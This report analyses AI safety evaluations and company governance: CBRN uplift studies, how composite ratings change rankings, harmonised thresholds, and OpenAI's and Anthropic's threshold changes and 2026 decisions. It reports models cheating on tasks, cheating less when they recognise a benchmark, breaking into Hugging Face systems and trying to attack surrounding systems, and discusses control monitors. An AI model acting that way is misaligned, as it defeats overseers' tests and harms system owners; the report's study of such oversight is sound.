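Experiments with people can correct the results of tests that are based only on a model's answers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), people with little relevant training planned simulated attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only a search engine, some used an AI model, and others started without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across the weapon types, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons.

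An overseer who saw only the quality of the instructions might have raised the alarm about every domain. The human study narrowed that concern, though a study in another case might widen it. Such studies are expensive, and they are hard to compare because researchers differ on who counts as a non-expert and which steps of an attack to include. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend setting these criteria in advance.

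### How adding up scores changes the winner

A composite score reduces many conflicting results to a single number. Its maker puts the measures on a common scale, weights them and adds them up, and the choices made at each step can change the ranking.

Scaling can turn a trivial difference into a large one. If three companies score 90, 91 and 92 on a test, a common method converts those scores to 0, 50 and 100. The two-point gap then counts as much as the gap between a lowest score of 10 and a highest score of 90 on another test scaled the same way.

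The method of combining scores matters just as much. In the next table, company A is strong in two areas and very weak in a third, while company B is middling in all three. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90, 90, 20 | 65, 65, 60 |
| Ordinary average | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| Worst score | 20 | 60 |

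The ordinary average ranks A first because a point gained in one area makes up for a point lost in another. With the geometric mean, A would need to gain about 4.5 points in a strong area to offset losing one in its weak area. Using the worst score allows no compensation. If the 20 is for protection against biological weapons and the 90s are for politeness and accuracy, the ordinary average is a bad choice. But every noisy test added gives the worst score another chance to fall by accident, much as extra tests cause false alarms under an "any test" rule.

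### Ratings of AI companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit. It used 65 weighted criteria in four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while the median was 18. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

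Small gaps like the one at the top depend on how the raters add up the scores. The figures below are results for six companies, recalculated from their scores in the four areas.

| Company | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 18.3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
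| NVIDIA | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |

Using the geometric mean reverses the order in each of these three pairs of neighbours. Anthropic's lead comes largely from governance, where it scored 49 to OpenAI's 35. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total, instead of 25, and the other three areas shared the rest equally. The larger gaps depend less on how the scores are combined. For example, both companies beat Cohere, which came last with 8 per cent, in every area.

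The scores measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did or how well it worked. They are also out of date, since Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. But the report publishes its scores with quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Few people will read them all, but anyone who disputes the total can check the part they care about or recalculate the ranking with other weights.

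The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, covers much more than written frameworks, with 33 indicators in six domains. A rater could also test the models themselves, for example by recording how often agents built on them cheat on a set of tasks. A company might then rank first for its promises and second for its models' behaviour, and both rankings could be right because they measure different things.

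Rating companies on such results would also require choosing how to combine the rates of their different models. Suppose a company's strongest model cheats in 8 per cent of runs and its cheapest in 62 per cent. A plain average would give the company 35 per cent, which describes neither model. A low rate may also understate how often a model cheats outside benchmarks if it cheats less when it recognises one, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment.

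The published ratings of AI companies overlap too little to show how often raters agree. In one clear disagreement, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The Future of Life Institute's index also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, where Meta did better, whereas the other raters also considered factors such as safety research and system cards.

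### What happened with sustainability ratings

Investors have faced this problem for longer. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and fund managers use the ratings to decide what to buy. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies and found that the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. A company could therefore get a good rating from one agency and a mediocre one from another.

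The study sorted all the agencies' indicators into common categories and then separated three reasons for the disagreement. Differences in measurement, where agencies judge the same thing differently, accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence. To rate a firm's treatment of workers, for example, one agency might use staff turnover and another the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something another leaves out, such as lobbying, accounted for 38 per cent. Differences in how much weight agencies give each category accounted for only 6 per cent.

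If AI ratings are similar, agreement on weights would settle a few close contests, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of the disagreement would remain. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that measurement is a serious problem in AI too, because tests of the same subject often rank models differently. Raters could make more progress by publishing how they scored each item than by debating the formula for the total.

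Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm seemed to influence its scores in individual categories. Ratings of AI companies run the same risk. In Stelling and colleagues' study, one researcher did the initial scoring in three of the four areas for every company, and others then reviewed the scores. If a general impression of a company affected many of those scores, the 65 criteria would provide less independent evidence than 65 separate judgements. Having different people score each area, without seeing the other scores, would reduce this risk, though they would probably still recognise the company from its document.

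### Common thresholds for all companies

A shared standard could spare overseers from comparing thresholds that each company words differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a minimum threshold for each major risk and a common way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For hacking and biological weapons, the proposal defines the threshold by expected harm. For each kind of attack, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage per success, then subtracts the same figure for a world without the model. Suppose that without the model, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If the model raised attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total would be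 $450 million, an increase of $250 million. The analyst then adjusts for how the company releases the model. If restricting it to vetted users cut the added harm to a fifth, the figure would be $50 million. With a threshold of $100 million, the company would need more safeguards for a public release but not for a restricted one.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, which nobody can yet measure well. If the analyst thought that the model increased attempts but left the success rate at 2 per cent, the added harm from a public release would fall from $250 million to $100 million. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for hacking as illustrative judgements. They start from an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, a model that increased the damage by half a per cent would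 add between $500 million and $5 billion a year.

Common thresholds would not shorten the companies' lists, because firms could keep their own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have seventeen between them, plus up to three common ones. But someone comparing the companies on automated AI research could use one threshold instead of five. The proposed threshold for this risk is based on whether a model has pushed AI progress above its previous trend, rather than on estimates of harm. Anterola and colleagues say that this would cover the wording of all three companies.

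For misuse, much of the discretion would move from the wording of the thresholds to the numbers behind them. Each kind of attack needs three estimates with the model and three without it, so a calculation covering five kinds would need thirty, plus the adjustment for release. Whoever chose those numbers would strongly influence which models passed. This would still be an improvement if an independent body chose them in public before seeing a new model's results, because a company could no longer redefine the threshold to suit its own model. Outsiders could also see which estimate had decided the outcome, which they can't do when a company makes an overall judgement.

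A shared measurement procedure could also lead every company to make the same mistake. If they all used the same hacking test in the calculation and models learned to recognise it, all the results would be too low at once. Companies can be held to the same threshold without using the same tests, so regulators could require at least two kinds of evidence for each important estimate.

The proposal helps least with biological weapons, the only kind of misuse for which all three companies already have thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold for them. A regulator could still begin by asking every company to run the same kind of controlled study with human participants, using the same definition of a non-expert and the same steps of an attack. The companies' results would then be comparable even before anyone could say what level of risk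 is too high.

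## How AI companies have chosen, dropped and overruled metrics

For now, AI companies write their own thresholds, decide whether a model has reached them, and change them when they see fit. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped some metrics and redefined others. In 2026, each company slowed work on a new model, and test results were at most part of the reason.

Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies, which may never publish the cases in which they ignored a metric. Suppose a company acts on half of its alarming results and overrules the rest. If it publishes 90 per cent of its decisions to act and 10 per cent of its decisions to overrule, only one in ten of the published decisions will be an overruling. Company documents are more reliable about what the rules were, because outsiders can compare successive versions, and about lapses that a company chose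 to admit. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Admitting small lapses doesn't prove that a company would admit large ones, although Anthropic did later disclose the eleven months of contractor chats without biology filters.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

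When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it set five criteria, all of which a danger must meet for the company to track it. Tracking a danger means testing for it before major releases and preparing safeguards in case a model reaches a threshold.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify how frontier AI would lead to the harm |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm |
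| Severe | It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Nobody could do it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it |

OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement on the list. It removed persuasion, saying it did not fit the five criteria, but didn't say which it failed. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least, since propaganda tends to work slowly and opponents can answer it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

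There is a good case for dropping the persuasion category. A test before release is most useful when a company can use the result to choose a safeguard. A high persuasion score doesn't help with that choice, because the same skill helps both health campaigns and propagandists, and the damage depends on who uses the model and how they reach an audience. Investigators who look for suspicious accounts may catch more misuse than a test would. Dropping the category also freed staff to work on dangers that could kill thousands of people.

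The case against this is that manipulation can do lasting damage even when it works slowly. An election result, for example, usually stands even if people later learn how someone influenced it. The criteria also favour dangers that are easy to measure, so they can leave a serious danger off the list because nobody has built a good test for it.

OpenAI partly addressed that problem by creating a second list, called research categories, for dangers that don't meet all the criteria but need more study. For these it promised to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list but left persuasion off both. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but outsiders had far fewer commitments to hold it to. Putting persuasion on the research list would have taken little effort and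 kept most of the benefits of a shorter main list. OpenAI did bring harmful manipulation back in May 2026, in its separate legal framework.

OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, because they had played no part in its decisions. It went from four categories with four levels each to three categories with two. OpenAI committed to having adequate safeguards before it releases a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical. Removing ratings that trigger nothing is the least harmful kind of cut. Outsiders lost the early warning of a model moving from low to medium, but OpenAI still promised to report on its tests in each tracked category.

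The framework had fewer levels, but the remaining ones were still imprecise. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the safeguard standard for High models "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The framework also treats low and high scores differently. OpenAI sets a level in advance for each automated test to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below those levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not reached High or Critical and recommend no further action. If the model exceeds them, the group can accept the result or ask for a deeper study. It weighs all the evidence in both cases. Because low scores can end the review, it is especially important that the tests don't understate what a model can do.

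### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has redefined one threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. The threshold covers models that could take over or greatly speed up the company's own research, which might make AI improve faster than anyone can check it for dangers.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split in two: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
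| February 2026 | Merged into one: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year |
| April 2026 | Clarified that progress means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Clarified that progress must really speed up, not just be faster than it would have been without AI |

Under the 2025 version, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic didn't say in the notice who determined that the model had not reached the level. Two weeks later, it published the new policy, which no longer had the lower threshold.

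Anthropic had already found a sensible way to handle the doubt, though the timing looks convenient. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not it judged that the model had passed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the determination. When a company can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold, it is often practical to act as if the model has, at least when the required response is a report.

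The merger still weakened the policy. The remaining threshold is harder to reach, so overseers who prefer one threshold to two lose the earlier warning. GovAI also pointed out that Anthropic no longer commits to writing the case that the old lower threshold required, though its risk reports may include some of the same material.

Under the July clarification, AI tools could double the pace of AI progress without meeting this test for the threshold. This would happen if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without the tools, but the tools kept it steady. Anthropic reasons that steady progress is no sign of the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. That is a fair reason, but it also means that a slowdown with other causes could hide a large contribution from AI. Anthropic can still declare the threshold passed if its models could replace all its research staff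 at a competitive cost. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's other changes have included adding thresholds as well as weakening or removing them. In 2024 it had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, but decided that the level it had chosen did not justify stronger safeguards. Reaching the threshold would instead prompt more testing. In 2026 it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks it covers, without explanation according to GovAI, and added the risk of models escaping control. Because the thresholds keep changing, outsiders can't easily compare one year's verdict with the next.

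### From safety levels to written arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set fixed steps called AI Safety Levels. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move to the next level, which required stronger protections against misuse and theft. If those protections weren't ready, it would have to stop. Anthropic also planned to name the decisive tests in advance, but dropped that plan in October 2024. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that a fixed set might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

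Anthropic credits the fixed levels with pushing it to build filters for dangerous biology and chemistry requests, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of the third level. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory study with human participants, but those results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, the company has more powerful models.

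More evidence did not settle the question in this case because the quick tests were too easy and the study was too slow. A shorter list of the same tests would have left Anthropic just as unsure.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic mostly replaced lists of controls for future models with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. For known weapons, the developer should argue strongly that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it or steal it. This standard is more flexible than a list because a company could meet it in ways nobody has thought of yet. It is also harder to enforce, since people disagree about what makes an argument strong, as Anthropic notes. The new risk reports must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk.

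Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. GovAI's researchers at first reacted badly to the rewrite, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They became more positive after studying it. The old policy contained an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar protections, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

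One reason for the change, according to GovAI, is that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has passed a threshold if passing it brings expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's current thresholds fit that pattern.

| Threshold | Does Anthropic treat it as reached? | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Yes | Maintain or improve protections it already has |
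| Models escaping control | Yes | Describe the risk and its monitoring in risk reports |
| Novel weapons | No | Extend the protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the worst threats |
| AI research | No | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed risk reports |

Anthropic has accepted that it reached the two thresholds with the less demanding responses. Those thresholds also describe less advanced capabilities, so an entirely honest company would probably have reached them first. Anthropic is also already working on much of what it lists under AI research, so declaring that threshold reached is less demanding than it looks. Four thresholds at one company are too few to show whether the demands of the responses influenced which ones Anthropic accepted.

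A declaration with no consequences would be easy to make but pointless. It would be better for the first sign of danger to trigger a modest response, such as an outside review, and for someone outside the company to decide whether the more burdensome response must follow. America's nuclear regulator does roughly this when it responds to a white indicator with an extra inspection.

### Who decides, and who can stop them

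The three companies differ in how clearly they assign the final decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Company experts, with feedback from other staff | The Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | "The appropriate governance function" |
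| Who can block or reverse a decision | The board and the trust, whose approval is necessary in some cases | The board | Not named |

Anthropic's board and trust must approve a decision if it relies heavily enough on comparison with other companies' models, but the policy doesn't specify who judges whether it does. If the two executives do, they can influence whether they need anyone's approval. Under a similar provision, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly, find that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

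OpenAI's advisory group has little independent power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can make decisions without it and can reject its recommendations. The board's safety committee can demand information, and the board can reverse decisions, but only those it knows about.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can object, but they can't block anything. OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped showing unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 people still see them, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed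 its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

An overall judgement of risk makes it clearer who is responsible. Without one, a chief executive could point out that every team had passed its own test, an example of the problem of many hands. When two named officers have to approve a single conclusion, they can't blame a gap between the teams' work.

It doesn't make clear how those officers weighed conflicting results, so critics still can't show that a verdict broke a rule. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". This at least requires someone to make the judgement, but the body responsible isn't named, so outsiders have nobody to question.

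Fixed thresholds didn't avoid this problem, because the verdict on Opus 4.6 also depended on subjective assessments. The practical remedy is to keep the overall judgement and the signatures, but have the officers record, before testing, which results would change their minds.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply Critical, the highest level of its framework, for the first time. Its upcoming model, Astra, did very well on hacking tests. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

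On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. The threshold thus led OpenAI to act before anyone was certain that Astra had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

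The threshold was only one cause of the hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had then stopped some training for two weeks. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra to explain why the largest run was still on hold. The break-in had revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's own security, which no test of Astra's hacking skill would have measured.

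OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not rely on this score because it was concerned that the test had leaked into Astra's training data. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, part of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unknown flaws during the test.

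Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These demonstrations match the definition of Critical much better than a score on known flaws does, but they cover only two kinds of system. The definition requires "many", so someone had to judge that two were enough.

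OpenAI resolved that doubt cautiously, even though declaring the threshold was burdensome. This counts against the idea that companies always avoid burdensome thresholds. But by 1 September OpenAI had already added new safeguards, and in the same announcement it judged them good enough for release. Declaring Astra Critical that day was therefore a much smaller burden than it would have been in early August, and a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is.

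It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule about development. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. This complies with the rule if the new controls count as the safeguards and controls OpenAI had to specify. OpenAI could also argue that in early August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had stated in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising the update.

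The September announcement also gives results for the safeguards without the level of effectiveness that each must reach, which OpenAI is supposed to set under the framework. Readers can therefore see that the safeguards improved, but not whether they passed. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may stop some of the requests that the models did not refuse. In another test, designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

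Nobody signed either announcement by name. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the findings to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had promised in August to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but the September announcement includes no outside judgement on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

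OpenAI introduced a more precise rule during the same weeks. Automated monitors watch its models during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, whereas after a high test score it may lead to more discussion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. Pausing one activity is also much easier to order than delaying a whole model, so companies may accept such strict rules only for small decisions.

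### Anthropic delays a model it has not trained

Anthropic's main decision that autumn did not depend on a capability threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

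*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that announced the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to improve both. He said the decision was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. The paragraph mentions no capability threshold or test result.

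Capability tests could hardly have triggered this decision, because there was no model to test yet. A company can extrapolate from its previous models, but the decision in November depended on whether its protections were good enough for the next one. Measuring those protections, for example by how long a team of expert attackers needs to steal a model, would have been more useful than another set of virology questions.

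The decision also shows that a company can be cautious without a rule that requires it. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In November it used that freedom to delay training. This put it at some competitive disadvantage, since the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders had no rule by which to predict the delay, and they would have had none to cite if the chief executive had chosen to go ahead.

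Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns to Fortune (2026) in September. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown and an international agreement.

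*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes, among other remedies, legislation covering testing, auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic could make its own delay easier to check without waiting for a law. It could publish the security and alignment conditions that must hold before pretraining starts, and let the outside evaluators already working inside the company confirm that it has met them. Six weeks would then be an estimate of the delay, and training would begin once the conditions were met.
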